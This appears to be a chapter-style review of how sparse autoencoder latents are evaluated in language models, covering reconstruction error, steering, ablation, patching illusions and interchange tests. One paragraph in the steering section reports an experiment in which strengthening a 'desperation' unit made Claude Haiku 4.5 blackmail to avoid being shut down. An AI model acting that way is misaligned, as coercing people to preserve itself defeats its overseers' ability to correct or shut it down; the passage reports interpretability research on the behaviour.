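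However, the comparison depends on how the random direction is chosen. Gurnee chose every direction with equal probability, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose an activation has 100 coordinates, and one has a standard deviation of 10 while the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate accounts for 1 percent of the expected squared length of a perturbation in a uniformly random direction, but 100/199, or about half, if the perturbation varies as the activations do. If later layers depend heavily on that coordinate, the uniform perturbation will look harmless because so little of it falls there.

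In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) moved a real activation towards either another real activation or a random one drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The model's predictions changed sooner when the target was real, which suggested that the model is especially sensitive to its own features.

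Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from a starting activation to a target is the target minus the start, so every step also erases some of the original activation. Going from (4, 0) to (0, 4), for example, follows the direction (−4, 4), which removes the first coordinate as fast as it adds the second. An SAE's error doesn't necessarily erase any of the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to the starting one, drawn either from real text or from the matched random distribution, the gap between real and random directions nearly disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result.

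They then repeated Gurnee's test with the new directions. As Gurnee had found, the uniformly random points did much less damage than the reconstructions. The new perturbations generally came much closer to the reconstructions' damage, and at layer 6 they did almost exactly as much damage as the SAE's errors. The match varied considerably between layers, so the new baseline explains much of the gap but doesn't fully explain it at every layer.

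This makes the errors less mysterious, but they still do damage. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of real features, some added and some removed. An SAE whose errors do as much damage as such a mixture is making mistakes about things the model uses. The choice of baseline also doesn't change how much the loss rises, so the figure of 10 percent of GPT-4's compute still stands.

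Heimersheim and Mendel also studied what they call plateaus, the small regions around real activations in which the output barely changes. These may be a sign of error correction. They found that random activations don't have similar plateaus. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used this difference to test whether any plausible set of latents adds up to something that behaves like a real activation in the model.

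In one experiment, researchers swapped each latent active on a real activation for another that is active about equally often, keeping the strengths the same. Moving a real activation towards one of these mixtures produced the sharpest change in the last layer after 50 steps on average, compared with 41 steps towards another real activation and 52 towards a random one. When they also chose latents whose directions were at realistic angles to that of the strongest latent, the average fell to 43 steps. But even these mixtures had weaker plateaus around them than real activations did, and reconstruction error explained little of the difference. It therefore matters which latents occur together, and a dictionary that lists them separately leaves this out.

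### What the error contains

SAE errors can be partly predicted from the original activation, so they are not only noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) predicted the errors with a linear map from the activation, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. It typically explained about half of the variance in the error vector, ranging from 15 to 72 percent across SAEs. Predicting only the squared length of the error worked better, often explaining more than 90 percent of its variance.

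Shrinkage can make an SAE's error linearly predictable, but it does not fully explain this result. An SAE that always returned 0.9h would have an error of 0.1h, which a linear map predicts perfectly. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activation h, but the actual cosine similarity between them was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces of the activation space.

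We can divide the error into a linear part, which a linear map can predict, and a nonlinear part, which is the remainder. For example, if an SAE explains 80 percent of the variance and a linear map predicts half of the error, roughly 10 percent of the variance is linear error and 10 percent is nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, making the SAE wider at a fixed sparsity reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part about the same. If that continues, widening SAEs can reduce the error only so far. Gao and colleagues also found that a curve that levels off above zero fitted their reconstruction errors better than one that doesn't.

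The evidence for such a limit is weaker at other layers, where the nonlinear part fell somewhat as the SAEs grew. The encoder is also nonlinear, so if it activates the wrong latents, much of the resulting error could end up in the nonlinear part. To test this, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly affected the nonlinear part, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause.

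Engels and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one Gemma SAE's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. The researchers suspect the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. But the differences are small and come from a single starting SAE.

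Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction lowered the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Both parts therefore affect the model's output, and we can't dismiss the nonlinear part as noise. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so we can use a small SAE to predict where a much larger one will fail.

### Training on the model's output

Ordinary SAE training penalises reconstruction errors by their size, whatever their effect on the model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's output. They replaced activations in GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstructions and, keeping the language model's weights fixed, trained the SAE to minimise the KL divergence from the original predictions plus the usual sparsity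 penalty.

At the same number of active latents, these end-to-end SAEs raised the loss less than 45 percent as much as ordinary ones. Braun and colleagues also compared three SAEs at layer 6 with similar rises in loss:

| What the SAE learns to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
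| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Ordinary SAEs therefore use many latents for details that hardly affect the predictions. But an SAE trained only on the output can match the model's predictions while changing how the model produces them. The earlier sentiment model, for example, adds the second and third numbers to get its score, and represents a positive review as (2, 0, 1). An SAE could reconstruct this as (0, 1, 0). The score would still be 1, so the KL divergence would be zero, but the information would pass through a coordinate that the original model never uses.

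Something like this seems to happen in GPT-2. The output-only SAE moved activations in later layers much further from their original values than the ordinary SAE did. Output-only SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same predictions. At most a few of them could match the variables the model computes with.

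The SAE in the bottom row is also trained to keep the activations in later layers close to their original values. This largely fixed both problems. Later activations were about as accurate as with an ordinary SAE, and the latents were similar across seeds. The latents also scored at least as high on automated measures of interpretability. The main remaining drawback was that end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

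As with Menon and colleagues' extra loss term, a low substituted loss is weaker evidence about the latents when researchers train the SAE to achieve it. Braun and colleagues reply that we should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so optimising for that directly makes sense.

A separate test by Lee and Heimersheim doesn't favour end-to-end training. They pushed activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the text. At about 30 active latents per SAE, the output-only latents had the least effect on predictions. They suggest this is because output-only training spreads its directions more evenly through the space. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal sparsity may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at that sparsity.

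Later work has looked for ways to get the same benefit with less compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains an ordinary SAE, then adds a short final stage that combines KL divergence with reconstruction error. This significantly narrows the loss gap for little extra compute. Adapting the model can be faster still. On Gemma 2 2B, which has a loss of 2.48 without an SAE, Chen and colleagues reached 2.57 in 12 hours by training an ordinary SAE and then adapting the model, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, though, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss (2.67 against 2.70).

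### Keeping the error

If the aim is to study one latent, the experimenter can avoid most of this damage by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. Take an activation h = (3, 2) and an SAE with no bias and two active latents. Their decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and their strengths are 1.5 and 2. The reconstruction is

1.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 1.6)

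and the error is (3, 2) − (2.7, 1.6) = (0.3, 0.4).

Deleting the second latent under plain substitution leaves (1.5, 0). This differs from the original activation by (1.5, 2), but the latent only contributed (1.2, 1.6). The rest of the change is the missing error. If the experimenter adds the error back, the result is (1.8, 0.4), which is exactly the original activation minus the latent's contribution. In general, changing latent j from zⱼ to zⱼ′ gives

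h′ = h + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)dⱼ

The rest of the reconstruction cancels out. If the experimenter makes no edit, the model runs exactly as it normally would, however inaccurate the SAE is.

Comparing two substituted runs, one with the latent and one without, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates. On the original activation its value is 3, and deleting the latent while keeping the error lowers it to 0.2, a fall of 2.8. On the reconstruction its value is 2.3, and deleting the latent lowers it to 0, a fall of only 2.3. The latent's effect appears smaller because leaving out the error moved the neuron closer to its threshold.

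But keeping the error can leave some of the feature behind. In this example, the error (0.3, 0.4) equals 0.5 × d₂. If d₂ is a true feature direction, the feature's real strength is 2.5, and the SAE understates it by a fifth, which shrinkage could cause. Deleting the SAE feature then still leaves the true feature at strength 0.5. This could matter a lot if the model's output depends only on whether the feature is present. An edit with little effect may mean that the model doesn't use the feature, or that enough of it survived in the error.

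Chen and colleagues note that researchers who trace circuits of SAE latents have used error terms for this reason, although these terms make the circuits harder to interpret. The error keeps the model working, but nobody has explained what it contributes. Editing one latent while preserving the error can show the effect of that latent's contribution. To measure how much of the model's performance survives without the error, researchers have to replace the whole activation with its reconstruction.

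### One reconstruction, many dictionaries

When a model still works well after an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, the SAE has preserved most of the information the model needs for ordinary text. Much of that information may be simple. In GPT-2 small, the activation at a token often resembles the one the model would compute for that token without context. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the latents in a widely used GPT-2 SAE reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs.

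They then gave SAEs a lookup table with one learned vector for each token, so that the latents no longer had to store this information. The new SAEs reconstructed activations equally well with about 25 percent fewer active latents. The model's computation does depend on the current token, so latents for single tokens may well be real. But an SAE can score well on substitution largely by encoding which token is present, while reconstructing information the model computes from context much less accurately.

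A poor score doesn't mean that every latent is bad. A dictionary could contain perfect latents for half of a model's features and none for the rest, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction would still greatly damage the model's performance.

Substitution can't test individual latents because the later layers receive only their sum. The reconstruction (2.7, 1.6) could come from the two latents above, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), or from a dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths 2.7 and 1.6. Both dictionaries use two latents and give the model the same vector, so the loss is identical even if only one dictionary contains the variables that the model computes with.

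## Changing one latent at a time

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic strengthened an SAE latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the language model's answers shifted towards the bridge. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites this as the famous example of steering with an SAE. The demonstration showed that a direction learned without labels can control what a model writes about. It didn't show how many other latents work this well, how to pick them in advance, or whether the model relies on this direction when nobody intervenes.

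Researchers can ablate a latent, steer with it, or clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen value regardless of the text. If they add the reconstruction error back, each of these edits moves the activation only along that latent's decoder direction. The edit's effect depends on what the later layers do with the activation.

### Activity is a poor guide to effect

People usually choose a latent because its activity correlates with some behaviour, and then edit it to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how this can fail. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked latents for this task with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how important each latent is for predicting the answer. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero moved the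 probability only to 0.353. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero changed the activation only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been suppressing "Turkish".

They picked this example afterwards, and only from tasks where their own method of choosing latents had beaten FDFI. It illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

To predict an edit's effect, we need to know how the output responds to the particular change that the edit makes. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the change. For small edits, the average effect is approximately

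α = E[Δ(H)·∇F(H)]

E is the average over prompts, and ∇F(H) is the gradient, or how fast the output changes as each number in the activations changes. Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution. In steering, Δ is the same multiple of the decoder direction on every prompt. In ablation, Δ is minus the latent's current contribution. If a latent contributes 3 units along its direction and the output rises by 0.2 per unit, ablating it should lower the output by about 0.6. A single backward pass gives the gradient for a prompt, which can then be used to predict the effect of changing each latent at that layer.

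Activation statistics can't determine α in general. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the second is zero on every prompt. A model that computes F = x₁ and one that computes F = x₁ − 5x₂ give identical outputs on all the prompts, so any correlation, probe or ranking is the same for both. But adding the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the first model's output by 0.6 and lowers the second's by 3.4.

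Guo and colleagues prove a general version. If the average edit lies partly outside the space spanned by differences between the observed activations, then without further assumptions about the model, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. In their experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the differences between their activations spanned at most ten dimensions. Almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. With enough varied prompts, the differences might span the whole space, and this proof would no longer apply. The proof shows that activation statistics alone don't determine an edit's effect, but it doesn't show that they are always misleading.

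They also worked out where the error comes from in predicting an edit's effect with a linear probe, here a regression of the output on a latent's activity. One source is features that occur together. If two coordinates are always equal and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first finds a slope of 1, but steering the first has no effect. Another source is curvature. If half of the prompts sit on a low plateau of the output and half on a high one, a line fitted through them is steep, even though a small change to the latent has no effect on either plateau.

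Ablation adds a further problem because the size of the edit varies between prompts. Suppose a latent is active on one prompt in ten, at strength 10, and the output depends on it only on those prompts, by 0.5 per unit. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 5 on those prompts, or by 0.5 averaged over all prompts. Multiplying the average strength (1) by the average slope (0.05) would predict an average drop of only 0.05.

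### How well gradients predict the effect

Guo and colleagues tested the attribution on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream SAE per model and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple addition. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe.

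The probe did worse than a coin flip, but it read only the last token. It predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there, and the count treats that as a miss. Probes that read an average over all positions almost always predicted some change, but the sign of their predictions differed from that of the attribution in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

The gradient predicted the signs of effects better than their sizes, at least on some models. Within a task, its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only at 0.60 and 0.57 for the two Gemma models.

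For very small steering steps, the attribution was almost exactly right, as expected, because a gradient describes small steps. These steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent. Larger steps are a harder test. The table counts how often, in 28 combinations of model and task, each score was highest for the latent with the strongest steering effect per unit of movement. Picking a latent at random would succeed about 3 times.

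| Steering step | FDFI | Probe slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 × the latent's maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 × the latent's maximum activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

When a latent is set to five times its maximum activation, attribution predicts the effect hardly better than chance. Visibly changing a model's writing often requires large changes to a latent, so gradients can narrow the list of candidates, but researchers still have to run the edit.

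The attribution also helped to choose groups of latents. Groups chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. The comparison with FDFI was less clear, because attribution's groups had larger effects in 23 of 28 combinations but the confidence interval included zero. A larger effect isn't always better, since someone trying to remove one fact from a model would prefer a latent that affects little else.

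### Latents that detect and latents that steer

A latent can respond to a concept without being able to make the model write about it. Arad and colleagues measured these two abilities separately in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 100 random latents from each layer. They first used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly to a latent's decoder direction, to find the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. A latent's input score is the fraction of its top-activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they strengthened the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the increase in probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, weighted by its rank.

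In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". When the researchers steered the model strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 promoted "hair" but had an input score of zero. At moderate strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it just repeated "hair".

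When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score above 0.9, the average steered text contained 1.1 to 1.4 of the expected tokens, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 before filtering. Keeping random subsets of the same size didn't help. But this test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens are used to calculate the output score and to measure success.

A fairer test is AxBench, a benchmark on which another language model grades the steered text. The filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The paper's claimed gain of two to three times comes from comparing the filtered latents with lower scores that the benchmark's creators had published. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter.

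*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports, across several steering methods and tasks, that the latents with the best statistical scores are not the best for steering. Latents whose directions resembled that of a probe for the concept steered about equally well, so using several similar latents together may help.

The output score comes from running the model, but the logit lens that defines its target tokens sees only a latent's direct path to the output. Latents in the middle of a model act largely through later ones. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two units that both respond to "green" and promote green-related tokens. Both were active on the same token when they asked a model for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to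 "Red". Inhibiting the other did nothing. (The units came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the outputs of MLP blocks instead of rebuilding an activation.)

They then looked at which later units each of the two feeds into, and found that the ineffective one feeds into units for hexadecimal colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting that unit changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue). A unit whose ablation has no effect on one prompt may therefore still affect the answer to another.

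To see whether this works more generally, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking units. In each group, only one unit steered the model on a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each unit. Adding the tokens each unit promotes barely helped (0.446), while adding the downstream units instead improved the score to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, it scored 0.355. The gain is modest and the sample is small, and they present the result as preliminary.

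They also tried several units related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Strengthening one unit made it blackmail. That unit was the only one tried whose downstream connections suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it.

### The same latent, different effects

A latent that matters on many prompts may still push the output in a different direction each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) deleted one active latent at a time from Gemma 2 2B, in up to 64 contexts per latent, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a latent works like a control knob, these changes should point the same way in every context.

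The effects of changing a single latent almost never shared one direction. The researchers used three SAEs at layer 12 and looked first at latents involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 latents with enough data, only 25 had effects that shared one direction. Another 14 to 36 percent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several dimensions. The researchers also selected 239 latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and only 3 of these had effects that shared one direction.

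A latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another is doing the same job in both, but it has to raise the probability of different tokens. An inconsistent effect on the output is therefore a problem for steering, but not evidence that the latent is meaningless.

The exact counts depend on cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues chose, and many latents fitted none of the patterns they tested for. They also compared each deletion with the SAE's reconstruction rather than the original activation, which can distort a latent's effect.

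### The patching illusion

An edit can produce the expected effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. The sentiment model with three numbers was a constructed example. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a case in GPT-2 small.

Given a sentence that says Mary and John went to a store together and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier work found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, which heads in layers 9 to 11 use to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes almost nothing.

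Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the space of that block's neurons. They aimed to push the model towards the wrong name by copying the value along this direction from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. This removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name. But copying the activations of all the block's neurons increased the preference by 8 percent. The single direction seemed to carry a signal that the whole block didn't.

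The block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. The trained direction combined a component within those dimensions that differed between the two prompts with a component that could affect the output but normally hardly varied. Because the first component differed, copying a value along the combined direction from one prompt to the other also changed the second.

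We can detect the illusion by removing the ignored part of the direction and patching along what is left. Here, this reduced the effect from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. A direction trained in the residual stream passed a comparable test, with its effect falling only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. An effect above 100 percent means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

Not everyone accepts this account. There is another way to describe the same algebra, in which the block contains two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but find it implausible, because nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues dispute the claim that the pathway is dormant, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*

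Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that doesn't require settling the dispute. They compare the effect of changing a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation, which involves no learning. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole activation moves the output by 1 and changing one direction moves it by 3, the rest must move it by -2. In a small Qwen model given film reviews, a trained direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, training the direction to match the network's own effect instead of producing the largest one.

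A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept. By this measure, even the effect of the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, since it was 140.7 percent, while copying the whole activation there gave 123.6 percent.

Ordinary SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so it doesn't favor such directions. But trying thousands of latents and keeping the one with the strongest effect also selects for large effects, so anyone who does this should report the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place.

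### Values the model never sees

Pushing a latent far beyond its usual range gives the later layers an activation unlike any in training. The endless "hair" is one symptom. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times the maximum activation, the gradient was wrong by more than half for 65 to 74 percent of the latents that FDFI picked. Results at such strengths may reveal little about what a latent does in its usual range.

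Ablation is less likely to put the model in an unusual state, because a sparse latent is zero most of the time. But zero can still be unusual in context. If an experimenter deletes a latent for "dog" and leaves one for "golden retriever" active, the model receives a combination that real text would rarely produce. Copying a replacement value from a similar real prompt reduces this problem, although the new combination may still be unusual. Testing a range of strengths also helps.

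*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer trained on signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head uses these numbers to estimate where the particle came from.

The average activity of one latent rose with the brightness of the event. Setting the latent to zero increased the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones. Raising it also increased the error, which was lowest at the latent's natural value. The direction head is most accurate when this latent is near its natural value, as may be true of many other latents, and it doesn't treat a higher value as more brightness. Ablation alone could have wrongly suggested that the head uses the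 latent as a measure of brightness.

### When another route takes over

Ablation can also fail to detect a feature that the model uses. Suppose two latents, a and b, both carry the information that a city is in Texas, each at strength 1, and a later step computes min(1, a + b). Deleting either latent alone leaves the result at 1, while deleting both takes it to 0. Gradients don't help, because a small change to either latent has no effect.

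The backup may not be visible before the ablation. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on components that are normally inactive and start to contribute once another component has been ablated.

One remedy is to delete related latents together. Hoang and colleagues did this for a task in which the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary groups of words, using only prompts the model answered correctly. In the TopK SAE, deleting nine latents that were active on nearly all the prompts cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Deleting nine other latents, chosen at random from those with similar frequency and strength, left accuracy at 93.6 percent on average over 20 draws. The original nine latents matter as a group, though some of them may contribute nothing.

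### Controls of the same kind

Deleting nine latents is a bigger edit than deleting one, and any large enough edit will damage a model. Without the random sets in the last experiment, we couldn't tell whether the deletion had removed something specific or had done damage only because of its size. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend making control edits of equal size and measuring outputs that the edit shouldn't affect.

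Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues included controls from the start and fixed their criteria before the final tests. For each latent they deleted, they also deleted 20 others that were active about equally often. They left very active latents out of the controls because deleting one can cause widespread disruption. A latent counted as used by the direction head if it met three conditions. Deleting it had to raise the error by at least 0.05 degrees, the rise had to be at least two standard deviations above the average for the controls, and the effect had to be specific to events that show the concept, by the same margin.

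Their clearest latent responded to bright events with little noise. In pairs of one such event and one dim, noisy event, it was more active on the bright one about 91 percent of the time. Yet deleting it raised the direction error by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls. For scale, replacing the whole summary with its average value moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees. Setting the latent in noisy events to its value from bright, clean events also had no effect.

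The direction head sees only the 256 numbers, so no information can reach it by another path. But other latents in the same summary might carry the same information, which could explain why changing one latent had no effect. To test this, the researchers deleted 194 related latents at once. This also had no effect in three of four separately trained SAEs. In the fourth, it changed the output by about 10 degrees, which the researchers traced to a latent that the SAE needs for reconstructing activations in general.

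They then trained a second head on the same summary to predict the size of the direction error. This time, deleting the bright-event latent raised the predicted error by roughly a third, far more than the controls did, and the result held in all four SAEs. The uncertainty head therefore used a latent that the direction head did not use, even though both heads received the same activation.

Matching controls on frequency doesn't guarantee edits of equal size, because two latents can be active equally often but at very different strengths. Guo and colleagues adjusted for size more directly by dividing each group's effect by the size of the edit, and the groups they had chosen by attribution still beat those chosen by correlation. With 20 controls, an ordinary latent has a 1 in 21 chance of having a larger effect than all of them. In a search through thousands of latents, many would pass that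 test by luck, so it helps to also require a minimum effect and repeat the test on new data.

### From "can change" to "does use"

If an experimenter keeps the reconstruction error, uses realistic values and compares the result with matched edits, an edit that passes these checks shows that moving the activation along the latent's direction changes the output, on the texts and at the strengths tested. To support the stronger claim that the model normally computes with that latent, Lamsiyah and colleagues also want tests of the steps that are supposed to follow it.

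The Golden Gate Bridge latent illustrates the gap. When raising it makes the model bring up the bridge in answers about other things, this shows that the later layers can turn the direction into words about the bridge. To test whether the model normally uses the latent, researchers would have to start with text where it is active without intervention, such as a question about famous bridges in San Francisco. They could then lower it to its value on similar questions about other cities. If the model uses the latent here, this edit should make its answer worse than matched edits do, while leaving most of its other knowledge intact. The later units that read the direction should also change as the explanation predicts.

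Success would establish the latent's role only for that kind of question. In PolarBERT, two heads read the same summary, but the bright-event latent mattered for only one of them. In a language model, every later layer reads the residual stream, so a latent that is useless to most of them may be essential to one.

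## Tests against known concepts and circuits

Deleting or strengthening a latent usually tests a loose prediction, for example that the model will get worse at naming capitals. Researchers can run a more exact test when they know which pieces of information a task requires. They decide in advance which piece a latent should carry, work out what the model would answer if that piece had a different value, and check whether editing the latent produces that answer.

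### Swapping one variable between two inputs

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a stated prediction. Researchers write a causal model, a small program listing the variables they think the network computes and how those variables depend on one another. For 3 + 4 − 2, the program might add the first two numbers and then subtract the third. Suppose researchers think a certain group of latents stores this sum. To test this, they run the network on 8 + 5 − 4, where the sum is 13, and copy those latents' values into the run on 3 + 4 − 2. If they are right, the network should compute 13 − 2 and answer 11.

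This result is unlikely to be an accident, because 11 isn't the answer to either problem. If the latents stored the final answer, copying them would give 9. If they stored only the first number, it would give 10, and if the network didn't use them, the answer would stay at 5. Ablation separates these possibilities poorly, because deleting the latents might make the network wrong whether they stored the sum, the first number or the final answer.

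Researchers set each chosen SAE latent to its value on a second input and leave the reconstruction error unchanged. Each copied value is therefore one that the latent takes on a real input.

The score is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer. A high score supports the causal model only for the kind of input tested. Both inputs need to contain the same variables, so researchers tend to use short prompts built from a template. The result may not hold for ordinary text. A high score can also come from the patching illusion, in which patching produces the predicted answer through a route the network doesn't normally use.

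### A dictionary built from labels

A poor score on such a test could mean that the SAE is bad, or that no dictionary could do well at that point in the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a second dictionary from labels to distinguish these explanations. They used the task in which GPT-2 small reads about Mary and John and completes "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

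The supervised dictionary has a vector for each value of each attribute. A simple way to get one is to average the activations over all prompts with that value and subtract the overall average. The reconstruction for this prompt is then

ĥ = overall average + u(other name: Mary) + u(repeated name: John) + u(order: Mary first)

Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with this dictionary in three ways, starting with how well each approximated the activations. They replaced activations with reconstructions, as in the substitution experiments. To remove only what the dictionary captured, they also replaced each activation with the overall average plus the reconstruction error. Suppose the model normally scores "Mary" 3.0 higher than "John", but only 0.5 higher when it receives the average activation. If adding the error to the average raises the difference to 1.0, the error restores 0.5 of the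 2.5 lost, and the dictionary accounts for the other 2.0, or 80 percent.

The second comparison tested control over the model's behavior. To change "Mary" to another name inside the model, the researchers used a search to choose which dictionary elements to remove from the original prompt's activation and which to add from a prompt with the new name. They compared the effect with that of copying over the whole activation. They also counted the elements changed and measured the size of the edit, because replacing nearly everything would work with any dictionary. The search could choose different elements for every prompt and ignored their labels, so an SAE couldn't fail merely because it divided up the task differently from a person.

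For interpretability, they checked whether each latent was active on exactly the prompts with some simple property, such as "the repeated name is John".

The supervised dictionary did very well on all three. This is also evidence about superposition, because it shows that activations from a realistic task can break down into a sum of meaningful, overlapping directions. The SAEs found interpretable latents for the task but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. SAEs trained only on prompts from the task needed fewer changes to edit an attribute than SAEs trained on general web text. So a suitable set of directions existed at these points in the model, but the SAEs hadn't fully found it.

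Makelov and colleagues describe two ways in which the SAEs trained on the task failed. In occlusion, an SAE learns the stronger of two concepts and misses the other, even if their strengths differ only slightly. This is plausible given the training loss. If two perpendicular concepts have strengths of 1 and 0.9, representing the first reduces the squared error by 1 and representing the second reduces it by 0.81. An SAE limited to one more active latent will therefore represent the stronger concept, even if the weaker one matters more to the model's answer. In over-splitting, the SAE divides a two-valued attribute, such as which name comes first, among many latents with no clear meaning. Both failures also appeared in simple toy models.

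The comparison may be unfair to SAEs. The search chose latents that brought the activation geometrically closer to its target, so it could have used its limited number of changes on large differences that don't affect the answer. The comparison also covers only one task in one small model.

### Changing a city's country

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, extends interchange interventions to many facts about things such as cities. For example, to test whether some latents encode a city's country, the experimenter copies those latents' values from a prompt about Cairo into a prompt about Lima. The model should then say that Lima is in Egypt, but still say that it is in South America and that people there speak Spanish.

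The cause score is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes to the new value, and the isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. RAVEL averages the two into a disentanglement score. If 70 of 100 edits change the country and 80 of 100 checks on other attributes find no change, the cause score is 0.70, the isolation score is 0.80, and the disentanglement score is 0.75.

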